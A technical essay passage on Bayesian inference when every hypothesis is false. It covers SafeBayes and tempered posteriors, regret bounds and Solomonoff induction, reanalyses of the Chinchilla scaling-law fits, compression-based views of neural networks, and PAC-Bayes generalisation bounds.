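Grünwald and van Ommen's main example is a simulated regression. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew an input uniformly from between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to normal noise with mean zero. On tails, they placed the point at (0, 0). The learner averaged over polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50 and assumed normal noise with the same unknown variance at every input. These polynomials include the true curve, a flat line at zero, which has substantial prior weight. Only the assumption of constant noise is false. The best-in-class hypothesis is the flat line with a noise variance half that of the noisy points.

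With 100 data points, about half of them at (0, 0), the average curve under the posterior was well away from zero over most of the range. When the learner was trained on only the noisy points, its predictions were very good. This is odd because the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the line to be learned, so one would expect them to make the task easier.

Further experiments used 50 independent inputs instead of the powers of a single input, and only four of the 50 affected the outcome. As the data grew, the posterior at first moved towards models with more and more inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It then recovered, as expected from the concentration theorems for a class of fixed size, but those theorems don't limit how much data recovery takes. With 100 inputs, recovery took much longer. When the noise really was constant,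 the extra inputs made almost no difference.

The pattern suggests that a learner with infinitely many inputs might never recover. Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem, but for regression the evidence comes only from simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect was smaller but still present when the easy points had a little scatter, and one standard prior avoided it until the share of easy points rose. Several standard methods of model selection, including forms of cross-validation, also did badly on the same data, so the problem is not limited to Bayesian methods.

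The explanation depends on the difference between one hypothesis and an average of many. For a single hypothesis with noise variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{expected log loss} = \frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

At any fixed variance, a lower log loss therefore means a lower squared error. This formula does not apply to an averaged forecast. If many complicated curves agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, their average forecast is narrow near zero and wider elsewhere. No single hypothesis can produce such a forecast, because each assumes the same noise everywhere. The averaged forecast nevertheless resembles the real data more closely than the flat line with constant noise does.

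An averaged forecast can have a lower log loss than the best hypothesis but a higher squared error, as an invented example shows. Let the best-in-class variance be 1, so that the noisy points have variance 2. The flat line's log loss is then 0.92 nats at each (0, 0) point and 1.92 at each noisy point, an average of 1.42. Suppose the averaged forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 at zero and 1 elsewhere, and its centre is off by 1 at the noisy points. Its log loss is 0.23 nats at the (0, 0) points and 2.42 at the noisy points, an average of 1.32. Its mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 1 for the flat line.

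Log loss corresponds to the length of the code a forecaster would use for the data, and here the averaged forecast compresses the data better than any hypothesis in the class. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. A large lead over every hypothesis would be nearly impossible if the model were correct. When the data come from hypothesis $h$, the ratio of the averaged forecast's probability for the data to $h$'s probability has an expected value of at most 1, so the chance that the averaged forecast beats $h$ by $K$ nats or more is at most $e^{-K}$. In one of their runs, the averaged forecast was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 data points, which has a probability below one in a trillion under a correct model. A learner can therefore check for a large lead as a warning sign of misspecification.

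Whether the posterior has failed in this experiment depends on what the user wants from it. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend leaving Bayes' rule unchanged if only log loss matters. They recommend a smaller exponent on the likelihood if the goal is low squared error, a reliable estimate of that error, or finding the true curve.

### Choosing the exponent from the data

SafeBayes, the method they propose, scores each candidate exponent by going through the data in order. For each new point, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points and records the expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It then selects the exponent with the lowest total loss. A single hypothesis cannot gain from hypercompression, so a low total requires a posterior concentrated on hypotheses that are good individually. When Grünwald and van Ommen scored the averaged forecast instead,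 the best exponent tended to be close to 1 and the predictions did not improve.

In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an exponent near 0.4, and the resulting curve stayed close to the flat line. In the experiments with many inputs, it needed about twice as many data points as it did with a correct model to reach the same squared error. No method could be expected to do much better, because half the points were identical and carried little information.

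Wu and Martin explain why a small enough exponent can work. Let $p^*$ be the true density, $h^*$ the best-in-class hypothesis, and imagine replacing each hypothesis $h$ with

$$p^*(x)\left(\frac{h(x)}{h^*(x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

This imaginary class contains the truth, because setting $h = h^*$ leaves $p^*$. Ordinary Bayesian updating on it gives exactly the tempered posterior on the original class, because the unknown factors $p^*$ and $h^*$ are the same for every hypothesis and cancel. The argument works if $\eta$ is small enough that no imaginary density integrates to more than 1. In the example where the assumed standard deviation is 1 and the data are normal with standard deviation 2, this holds when $\eta$ is at most 1/4, the same value that corrects the coverage.

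For the two coins, no positive exponent meets the condition. With either coin as $h^*$, the density for the other totals $(3^{\eta} + 3^{-\eta})/2$, which always exceeds 1. Tempering changes the posterior odds to $3^{\eta(\text{heads} - \text{tails})}$, so the swings are slower but never stop. In the supplementary material to the 2017 version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen accept that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems of misspecification. Grünwald's 2012 convergence proof for SafeBayes also does not cover ordinary regression, because it requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can disagree about the probability of an outcome.

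The score used to pick the exponent can matter even in very small models. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulates a regression that omits one relevant input, so the unexplained variance is 2 but the model assumes 1. As the data grew, the exponent chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant, while the exponent chosen by the log loss of the averaged forecast on left-out points shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$. With this second method, the total weight of the data, $\eta n$, stays about the same as $n$ grows, and the posterior never concentrates. A likely reason is that a wide posterior also widens the averaged forecast, which makes up for the missing variance.

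There is less evidence from real data. Labarthe (2026), in *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified*, applied a variant of SafeBayes to six real networks, including one of karate club members and one of dolphins. The model places each member at a point in a two-dimensional space and gives nearby pairs a higher chance of a link. It fits some patterns badly. For example, if one member is linked to many others who aren't linked to each other, those others should all be close to that member but far from one another, and the space may not have room for this.

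The method selected exponents between 0.1 and 0.3 for all six networks. With flat geometry, these exponents reduced log loss on unseen links by 15.6% on average, and squared error by 11.6%. Most of the gain came from links where the standard posterior had given high probability to the wrong outcome.

The low exponents are weak evidence that the models are misspecified, though Labarthe takes them as confirmation. Grünwald and van Ommen found that SafeBayes usually picked an exponent of 1/2 or 1/4 in one type of regression even when the model and the prior were both right. Some of Labarthe's posterior calculations also did not clearly converge, and the SafeBayes variant used scored averaged forecasts rather than random draws. The log loss of those averaged forecasts improved at lower exponents, so the networks seem to show plain overconfidence rather than hypercompression.

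These findings may not extend to Bayesian neural networks, where the exponents that improve predictions are often above 1, giving so-called cold posteriors.

### Bayes' rule without a true hypothesis

If every hypothesis is false, the posterior cannot be the probability that each one is true. In 2016, Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a justification for it that does not need a true hypothesis. As Jewson explains, they treat updating as an optimisation problem. Among all ways $q$ of distributing weight over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

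$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}\left[-\log \text{likelihood}(h)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q, \text{prior})$$

The first term is the log loss of the hypotheses on the data, averaged over $q$, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. If $Z$ is the sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses, the two terms add up to $\mathrm{KL}(q, \text{posterior}) - \log Z$. The posterior minimises this sum because $\log Z$ does not depend on $q$ and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $q$ is the posterior.

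In the example with three coins and four tosses (heads, heads, heads, tails), keeping the prior gives a total of 3.22. Putting all the weight on the 0.8 coin, which fits best, raises the total to 3.67, because the penalty for moving away from the prior outweighs the better fit. The posterior gives 2.84, the lowest possible total.

Both terms can be justified without assuming that any hypothesis is true. The KL penalty makes updating coherent, meaning that a learner who processes the data in two batches ends with the same weights as one who processes them all at once. Log loss is essentially the only measure that both rewards honest probabilities and depends only on the probability given to what happened.

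If the hypotheses don't have to be probability models, the learner can replace log loss with another loss, and statisticians call the result a Gibbs posterior. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin used one to estimate the smallest change in a medical measure that patients notice as a benefit, without modelling how the data arose. The choice of loss determines which hypothesis counts as best. For example, a learner who summarises skewed incomes by a single number will converge on the mean under squared error and on the median under absolute error. Many ways of scoring a probability model's forecasts lead to the same true parameter when the model is correct, but they can lead to different parameters when it is false.

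The optimisation does not fix the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss leaves the best hypothesis unchanged but narrows the posterior, as if every observation had occurred twice. Measuring delivery times in seconds instead of minutes multiplies squared error by 3,600, which would make the learner much more certain without any new evidence. Log loss has a natural scale when some hypothesis is true, because the likelihood is then the actual probability of the data. Without a true hypothesis, there is no comparable reason to set the likelihood's exponent to 1. Jewson therefore warns that the optimisation does not guarantee that the stated uncertainty is meaningful. The 67% interval solves the optimisation just as a well-calibrated interval would.

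The KL penalty can also be questioned because it is infinite for any $q$ that puts weight where the prior has none, so a bad prior can exclude good hypotheses permanently. Mildner and colleagues study penalties with an upper limit. They prove that the weights then concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest loss, whatever the prior, under conditions on the loss and on the distributions the learner can choose. Changing the penalty this way generally gives up the coherence between batches that motivated KL divergence.

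The variational reading also gives no reason to forecast with the posterior predictive. Its first term averages the hypotheses' losses, whereas the posterior predictive averages their forecasts. In the two-coin example, after 54 heads and 46 tails, the posterior is almost certain of the 0.75 hypothesis, and its average loss plus the penalty is 80.0 nats. Equal weights give 83.7, which is worse. But a learner who had kept equal weights and averaged the forecasts would have lost only 69.3 nats on those 100 tosses, about ten fewer than the best single hypothesis.

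## How can predictions be good when every hypothesis is false?

A Bayesian who averages a list of hypotheses never does much worse in total than the best one on the list, even if all of them are false. The proof takes two lines. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior weight of hypothesis $h$, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that the prior-weighted mixture of all hypotheses gives to a whole sequence of data $x$. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

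$$M(x) = \sum_{g} \pi(g)\, g(x) \;\geq\; \pi(h)\, h(x),$$

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log M(x) \;\leq\; -\log h(x) + \log \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

$M(x)$ is the product of the learner's successive forecasts, so the left side is the total log loss of the posterior predictive. The right side is the total loss of $h$ plus a constant. If $h$ is the best hypothesis in the class, the constant bounds the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of $h$.

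Suppose a learner gives equal weight to $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million. The regret is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million yes-or-no outcomes, that is at most 0.00002 bits per outcome. Doubling the number of hypotheses would add only one bit to the total. In the example with three coins, after 140 heads in 200 tosses, the 0.8 hypothesis has a total log loss of 127.8 nats and the Bayesian learner has 129.2. The difference is $\log 4$, because the 0.8 hypothesis started with a prior weight of 1/4.

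The derivation uses no assumptions about the true source, so the bound holds even if the observations depend on each other, their source changes halfway through, or an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. MIRI's essay explains the bound by treating hypotheses as experts and the posterior as the learner's trust in them. After each outcome, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the outcome, divided by the probability the learner gave it. Since no weight can rise above 1, the learner's total log loss can exceed that of an expert with starting weight $\pi(h)$ by at most $\log 1/\pi(h)$.

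With continuous parameters, every single hypothesis has prior probability zero, so this version of the bound is infinite. But hypotheses very close to the best one predict almost as well, and together they have positive weight. In a smooth model, the extra loss per observation grows with the square of the distance from the best-fitting parameter. Hypotheses within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of it therefore lose only a constant amount more over $n$ observations. With $d$ parameters, the prior probability of this neighbourhood is proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, and the regret is roughly

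$$\frac{d}{2}\log n + \text{constant}.$$

For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the regret is 3.3 nats after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and 5.6 nats after 70,000 heads in 100,000. The total keeps growing, but the regret per toss falls from 0.003 nats to 0.00006. The regret is higher if the best parameter is at the edge of its range. If all 1,000 tosses are heads, it is $\log 1001$, or 6.9 nats.

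### Competing with every computer program

A program of $k$ bits has a weight of at least $2^{-k}$ in Solomonoff's mixture, so the mixture's total log loss is at most $k$ bits more than the program's. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI, the ideal agent built on this mixture, does not have to assume that the world is computable. They interpret the programs as forecasters, and the bound holds relative to each one whether or not any of them describes the world.

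For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number that no program can compute. The true source is then outside Solomonoff's class. But a short program can forecast each toss from the frequency of heads so far, and its total loss over $n$ tosses is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ more than that of a forecaster who knows the true chance. Solomonoff's mixture loses at most a constant more than this program, so its average loss per toss also approaches the best possible.

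*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) extends the comparison to Bayesian learners with continuous parameters. It constructs a single program that draws a region of parameter values from the prior, generates an observation from the centre of that region, and keeps narrowing the region as it generates more. The rounding error at step $t$ is at most $1/t^2$ nats, so the errors total at most about 1.64 nats over an endless sequence. Solomonoff's mixture therefore loses at most a constant more than the Bayesian learner on any data. The constant depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the model. The proof requires the parameter set to be bounded and the probabilities to stay above some positive minimum.

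The constant can be very large. A network with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes over a trillion bits to write down, so on a shorter text the bound barely limits how much worse the mixture's predictions can be than the network's. The bound also applies to a program that trains the network on the text so far. This program is much shorter, perhaps a few million bits, because it needs only the architecture and the training procedure.

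### The limits of the guarantee

A learner with low regret can still predict badly if its best hypothesis is poor. For example, a learner that treats the repeating machine's tosses as independent soon predicts as well as its best hypothesis, but still loses more than twice as much per toss as the true source. Even Solomonoff's mixture does no better than chance on some completely determined sequences, such as the binary digits of Chaitin's constant (the probability that a randomly chosen program halts). No program can predict those digits better than a coin flip.

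The bound also compares the learner only with single hypotheses. In the example with two equally bad coins, a fixed average of the hypotheses beats both, but the Bayesian learner moves away from that average.

Another limit is that the guarantee covers the total log loss on the data actually seen, but not when that loss occurs. Suppose a million hypotheses agree for a year, and then something happens to which only one of them gave much probability. The learner can lose nearly all 20 bits on that one forecast. If the data are independent draws from one source, low average loss in the past is evidence of low loss in the future, but this no longer follows when the source changes. MIRI's essay adds that, without realizability, a learner with bounded regret may still have poorly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of simple quantities such as a mean.

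### Three parts of the loss

The regret bound reduces the question of why predictions are good to the question of how good the best hypothesis is. For a source $P$, a best-in-class hypothesis $h^*$ and a learner's forecast $Q$, the expected log loss on a new observation splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{H(P)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P, h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P, Q) - \mathrm{KL}(P, h^*)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

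The irreducible part, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the source, which is the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The approximation part is the extra loss from using a class that excludes the true distribution, and it is zero in a realizable problem. The estimation part is the extra loss from learning from limited data.

For a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, the irreducible part is 0.611 nats, and the approximation part is 0.028 nats if the class contains only the hypotheses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. After three heads and a tail, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.62, which is closer to the truth than any of the three hypotheses, so the estimation part is negative, at −0.015 nats. For a neural network, the estimation part also includes any failure of training to find the best weights.

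### What a scaling law measures

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the loss with a formula that has one term for each part:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a larger model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

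Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and found that the original curve fitted them poorly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding the published exponents made the errors worse. Their corrected fit has a constant $E = 1.8172$, a size term with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$, and a data term with $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

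For a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected fit gives a loss of 1.97 nats per token, of which 1.82 is the formula's constant term. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the actual next token would be about 14%, and unlimited parameters and data would raise this only to about 16%. Halving the term for model size would take about seven times as many parameters. That term stays above zero at every finite size, as one would expect if every network in the family is misspecified.

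*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same formula to 217 points from the Chinchilla experiments in two ways, measuring errors either in the loss or in its logarithm. The table shows the results, in nats per token, of applying each fit to a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Fit | Constant | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
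|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Czech and colleagues, errors in log loss values | 1.893 | 0.079 | 0.043 | 2.014 |
| Czech and colleagues, errors in loss values | 1.905 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 2.023 |

The size term is about 0.08 in every row, but the constant varies by 0.21, more than the size and data terms combined in any of the later fits. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.03 for their constant, but it rises from 1.82 to 1.89 if they include five outlying models they had left out.

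The constant is the value the fitted curve approaches as parameters and data grow without limit. It is often read as the entropy of human text, but the two may differ. Some patterns in the text may be too hard for every model in the experiment to predict, such as the prime factors of a very long number. These would add the same loss at every size, so the fit would include that loss in the constant along with real randomness. Any part of the loss that shrinks very slowly would also look constant over the range tested. In that case, the real approximation error is larger than 0.08 nats. The constant could also be too low if the curve flattens sooner than the formula predicts.

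The runs may not determine the curve well either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for other curves that fit at least as well as the standard method's. Across four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this difference comes from imperfect fitting, because the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 when extended to 300 times the range of the data.

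Chinchilla's practical advice depends less on the constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found the recommended balance of parameters and data robust to the various changes it tested.

### An account of scaling for misspecified learners

Hong Jun Jeon and Benjamin Van Roy use information theory to derive a similar division of the loss. They take the steady gains from larger models as evidence that text is more complex than the models people fit to it. This evidence is not conclusive, since larger networks could also improve because they are easier to train.

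In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), the true source comes from a broad distribution, and the learner applies Bayes' rule with a different prior, which may exclude that source. Jeon and Van Roy prove that the learner's average excess loss over $T$ examples is at most the sum of a misspecification error and a statistical error. One part of the misspecification error is the excess loss from predicting with an approximation from the learner's class instead of the true source. The statistical error comes from having to learn that approximation, and it goes to zero as $T$ grows. The proof allows any choice of approximation, so on a small dataset, a crude one that can be learned from few examples may give a better bound than an accurate one that needs more.

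Jeon and Van Roy use "misspecification" for any wrong prior, including one that covers the truth but gives it too little weight. Such a prior adds a fixed amount to the total error, equal to the KL divergence between the correct prior and the wrong one. If this divergence is finite, the added error per example falls to zero as the number of examples grows. A prior that excludes the truth can leave an error that more data won't remove.

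Their example is a linear regression with $d$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, in which the learner ignores one input. With unlimited data, the bound on the excess loss is $1/(2d\sigma^2)$ nats per example. If the learner also assumes more noise than there is, to allow for the missing input, the bound falls to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + 1/(d\sigma^2))$. With 10 inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the bound falls from 5 nats to 1.2. The assumption about the noise is false, but it makes the forecasts much better.

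In the neural network example, the data are assumed to come from an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, while the learner considers only networks with $n$ hidden units. A number $K$ controls how evenly the true network's output weights are spread, and a few units dominate when $K$ is small. The misspecification error is at most $10(K+1)/n$. With 10 inputs, $K = 100$ and a million examples, a network with 10,000 units has a misspecification error of at most 0.10 nats and a statistical error of at most about 0.06. With 100,000 units, the network has as many input weights as there are examples, yet the limit on the misspecification error falls to 0.01 and the limit on the statistical error stays at about 0.06. The extra width barely changes the limit on the statistical error because learning the approximation takes information about the few units that matter, and their number hardly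 changes.

If computing power is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, then on a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer examples. Minimising the bound implies that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate as the budget increases, as Hoffmann and colleagues found. However, both errors in the theory are roughly inversely proportional to the size of the network or dataset, so they fall much faster than in the Chinchilla fit, where the exponents are about 0.35. The theory therefore accounts for the balance between parameters and data better than for the rate of improvement.

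*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) acknowledges that its analysis covers only one hidden layer, assumes perfect Bayesian inference and minimises an upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself. The theory also assumes that the true source is drawn from the broad distribution, and its result is an average over that distribution. The regret bound doesn't need this assumption, but it doesn't limit how bad the best hypothesis can be.

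### Trained networks as compressors

Trained networks are not exact Bayesian mixtures, so the regret bound does not directly apply to them, but we can still measure their total loss in the same way. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have. They agree in advance on an architecture, initial weights and a training procedure. Alice encodes the first batch of labels using the untrained network's forecasts, and Bob decodes it using the same forecasts. They each train on that batch, use the updated network for the next one, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. Alice doesn't need to send the weights, because Bob can reproduce them.

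The number of bits Alice sends is the prequential code length, which is the network's total log loss on labels it had not yet trained on. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured this length on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Sending the 60,000 training labels takes about 199,000 bits without a model, and it took 4,100 bits, about 2% as many, with the paper's network. The network also reached 99.5% accuracy on separate test images.

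This result does not depend on any hypothesis being true, and memorisation cannot explain it. A large network can memorise random labels after seeing them, but it cannot predict the next one, so each label would still take at least 3.3 bits on average to send. For any code fixed in advance, the chance of saving $k$ bits or more on random labels is at most $2^{-k}$, and here the saving is about 195,000 bits. Researchers choose architectures and settings partly by trying them on datasets like MNIST, but telling Bob which of a million settings to use would add only 20 bits.

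The prequential code also gives a rough measure of how much a network has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final model as the area between the learning curve and the loss it approaches with more data. For the corrected Chinchilla fit with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this area is about 240 billion bits, or 3.4 bits per parameter. The formula $(d/2)\log n$ would give about 20 bits per parameter.

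The difference does not by itself show that the network is unusually simple. The formula leaves out a constant that grows with the number of parameters, which matters with only 20 tokens per parameter. In Jeon and Van Roy's regression with the correct prior, a noise variance of 1 and 20 examples per input, the corresponding figure is only about 2 bits per parameter. The estimate also relies on a fitted curve that nobody has checked over the whole range. As *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes, the prequential code is only one way to describe the data and the model together, so a shorter description may exist.

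*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures the corresponding quantity as the prequential code length minus the final network's loss on the same labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, this quantity had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error. The correlation is weaker evidence for a link between compression and generalisation than it seems. When the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the subtracted loss is close to zero, so the quantity is nearly equal to the total loss on labels the network had not yet been trained on. A network that predicts new labels well throughout training will usually also do well on a test set. The correlation therefore doesn't show why training on real data finds such networks, a question that explanations based on simplicity bias try to answer.

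## Why do networks with room to overfit still generalise?

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that standard image networks could fit the training labels. A network trained this way can only guess on new images, but networks of the same design trained on the real labels classify new images well. The capacity to memorise therefore does not determine whether a network generalises.

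This is a problem for theories that bound a learner's error using the flexibility of its whole hypothesis class. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how closely the functions in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. The theory bounds the error on new data by the training error plus twice this complexity and a small correction. A class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, so the bound is above 2. Such a bound is called vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that frameworks that weigh individual hypotheses, instead of measuring the size of the class, have provided better tools for decades.

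### A bound without a true hypothesis

If a classifier is chosen before anyone looks at the data, and the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, then by Hoeffding's inequality its training error falls short of its true error rate by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With a million examples and $t = 0.01$, the bound is $e^{-200}$. But training selects a classifier after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some bad ones will fit well by luck.

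The countable-hypothesis bound deals with this by dividing a total failure probability $\delta$ among the hypotheses. A hypothesis $h$ with prior weight $\pi(h)$ gets the share $\pi(h)\,\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $t$ gives the margin of error for $h$. The shares add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every hypothesis satisfies

$$R(h) \;\leq\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{\pi(h)} + \log \frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

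Here $R(h)$ is the expected error on a new example and $\hat{R}(h)$ is the training error. The term $\log 1/\pi(h)$ grows as the prior $\pi$ gives $h$ less weight, and $\log 1/\delta$ grows as we require more confidence in the bound. If the loss varies over a range of width $\Delta$ instead of 1, the square root is multiplied by $\Delta$.

A prior like Solomonoff's gives a weight of about $2^{-k}$ to a network that compresses to a file of $k$ bits. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the gap between training error and true error is at most about 0.19 for a network that compresses to 100,000 bits, and at most about 0.06 for one that compresses to 10,000 bits. The bound becomes vacuous once the file exceeds about 2.9 bits per example, a limit that ten million uncompressed 32-bit weights would far exceed. Such bounds can be fairly tight. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10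 error of a model with millions of parameters.

The bound also accounts for networks that memorise random labels. A network that has memorised a million random yes-or-no labels still has an error rate of 50% on new ones, so the bound can hold for it only if its description takes at least about 720,000 bits. A direct count raises this minimum to nearly a million. The class contains such networks, but they have no short description. A network with the same architecture that fits real labels may have a much shorter one, which would make the bound on its error tighter.

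The proof assumes independent examples from one source, a bounded loss, and a prior chosen independently of the data. It does not assume that any hypothesis is true. Wilson stresses that the prior need not contain the truth or match the training procedure's biases, since a badly chosen prior loosens the bound without making it false. Unlike the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures, this bound requires independent examples, but in return it applies to new data from the same source.

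A PAC-Bayes bound extends the idea to a distribution $q$ over hypotheses. In one standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}[R(h)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q}[\hat{R}(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q, \pi) + \log \frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The left side is the expected error of a hypothesis drawn at random from $q$. If $q$ puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the KL penalty is $\log 1/\pi(h)$, as before. The penalty is smaller if $q$ is spread over several hypotheses. With a million hypotheses of equal prior probability, it is 13.8 nats if $q$ selects one, but 6.9 if $q$ is spread evenly over a thousand that fit equally well. For a neural network, this favours solutions where many weights can vary without much effect on the loss. The learning coefficient of singular learning theory measures this freedom more exactly.

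The distribution $q$ need not be a Bayesian posterior, but the posterior is the choice of $q$ that minimises the expected total log loss on the training data plus this same KL penalty. Versions of the bound for log loss therefore give a reason to use the posterior that is based on performance on new data and doesn't assume that any hypothesis is true. These bounds apply to the average loss of individual hypotheses drawn from $q$, but a Bayesian averages the hypotheses' predictions before making a forecast. Second-order PAC-Bayes bounds are designed to account for this difference.

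### A soft preference for simple solutions

Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for some solutions over others that rules none out. His main example is a high-degree polynomial whose training loss includes the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on $x$ and 1,024 if it is on $x^{10}$. The polynomial therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. In simulations on three problems of varying complexity, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15 at every training set size.

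Restricting the hypothesis class instead risks misspecification. For example, a network that treats every rotation of a molecule identically is misspecified if the symmetry is only approximate. Wilson reports that networks with a soft bias toward symmetry often matched the restricted ones when the symmetry was exact, and did much better when it wasn't. Wilson and Izmailov make the same case in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* with a plot of airline passenger numbers. The true function is probably not a polynomial, but some polynomial of degree 10,000 comes closer to it than any straight line or cubic can. They recommend the larger class, with a prior that makes wildly varying curves unlikely.

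On this view, benign overfitting is an ordinary result of combining flexibility with a soft bias. The term describes a model that can fit noise perfectly and still predict well on structured data. Wilson and Izmailov tested this on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions. With random labels, it reached 100% accuracy in training and 10.4% on new images, which is about chance. With the real labels, it reached 72.8% in training and 54.3% on new images. This matches neural networks only loosely, because a network usually fits nearly all the real labels too, but it shows that a model with a smooth, well-understood prior can memorise noise.

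For a two-class version of the task, they also estimated the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to all its training labels before seeing them. It fell steadily as they altered more labels, which means the total log loss of the posterior predictive rose.

Double descent is the pattern in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Linear regression shows why the error peaks. Suppose a learner fits 100 examples with independent normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, choosing the smallest weights when many solutions fit perfectly. The noise then adds about 1.0 to the expected squared error with 50 inputs, 10 with 90 inputs, 11 with 110 inputs and 0.11 with 1,000 inputs. Near 100 inputs, the learner has hardly any choice of solution, and fitting the noise requires huge weights. With 1,000 inputs, it can spread the noise over many small weights.

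The same shrinkage can also remove most of the signal. If all 1,000 inputs matter equally, the smallest solution misses 90% of the signal on average. The extra inputs are harmless only if the signal lies mainly in a few strong directions, so that the weak directions can absorb the noise. This is a condition on the data, so it can't be verified by counting parameters.

Averaging over many solutions can remove the double-descent peak in test error. Wilson and Izmailov trained image networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 after shuffling 20% of the labels. Single networks showed clear double descent. An average over several regions of weight space, each found by a separate training run, improved steadily with width, and deep ensembles followed a similar pattern with slightly lower accuracy.

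A soft bias doesn't guarantee good generalisation when the model is misspecified. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the fit drifted towards complicated curves despite such a bias. The bounds can show that a learner's choice is good once it has been made, but they don't ensure that the learner makes a good choice.

### Bounds for language models

The puzzle is different for language models, which are usually trained on each document once and often have fewer parameters than training tokens. They have less opportunity to memorise everything, but they still have billions of weights. The simple generalisation bounds also don't apply to them, because tokens depend on each other and the log loss on a token has no upper limit.

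Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat whole documents as the independent examples. To limit the loss, they mix the model's prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and 1% guessing, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits. So that the models take few bits to store, they train only a small set of numbers that control low-rank changes to random starting weights.

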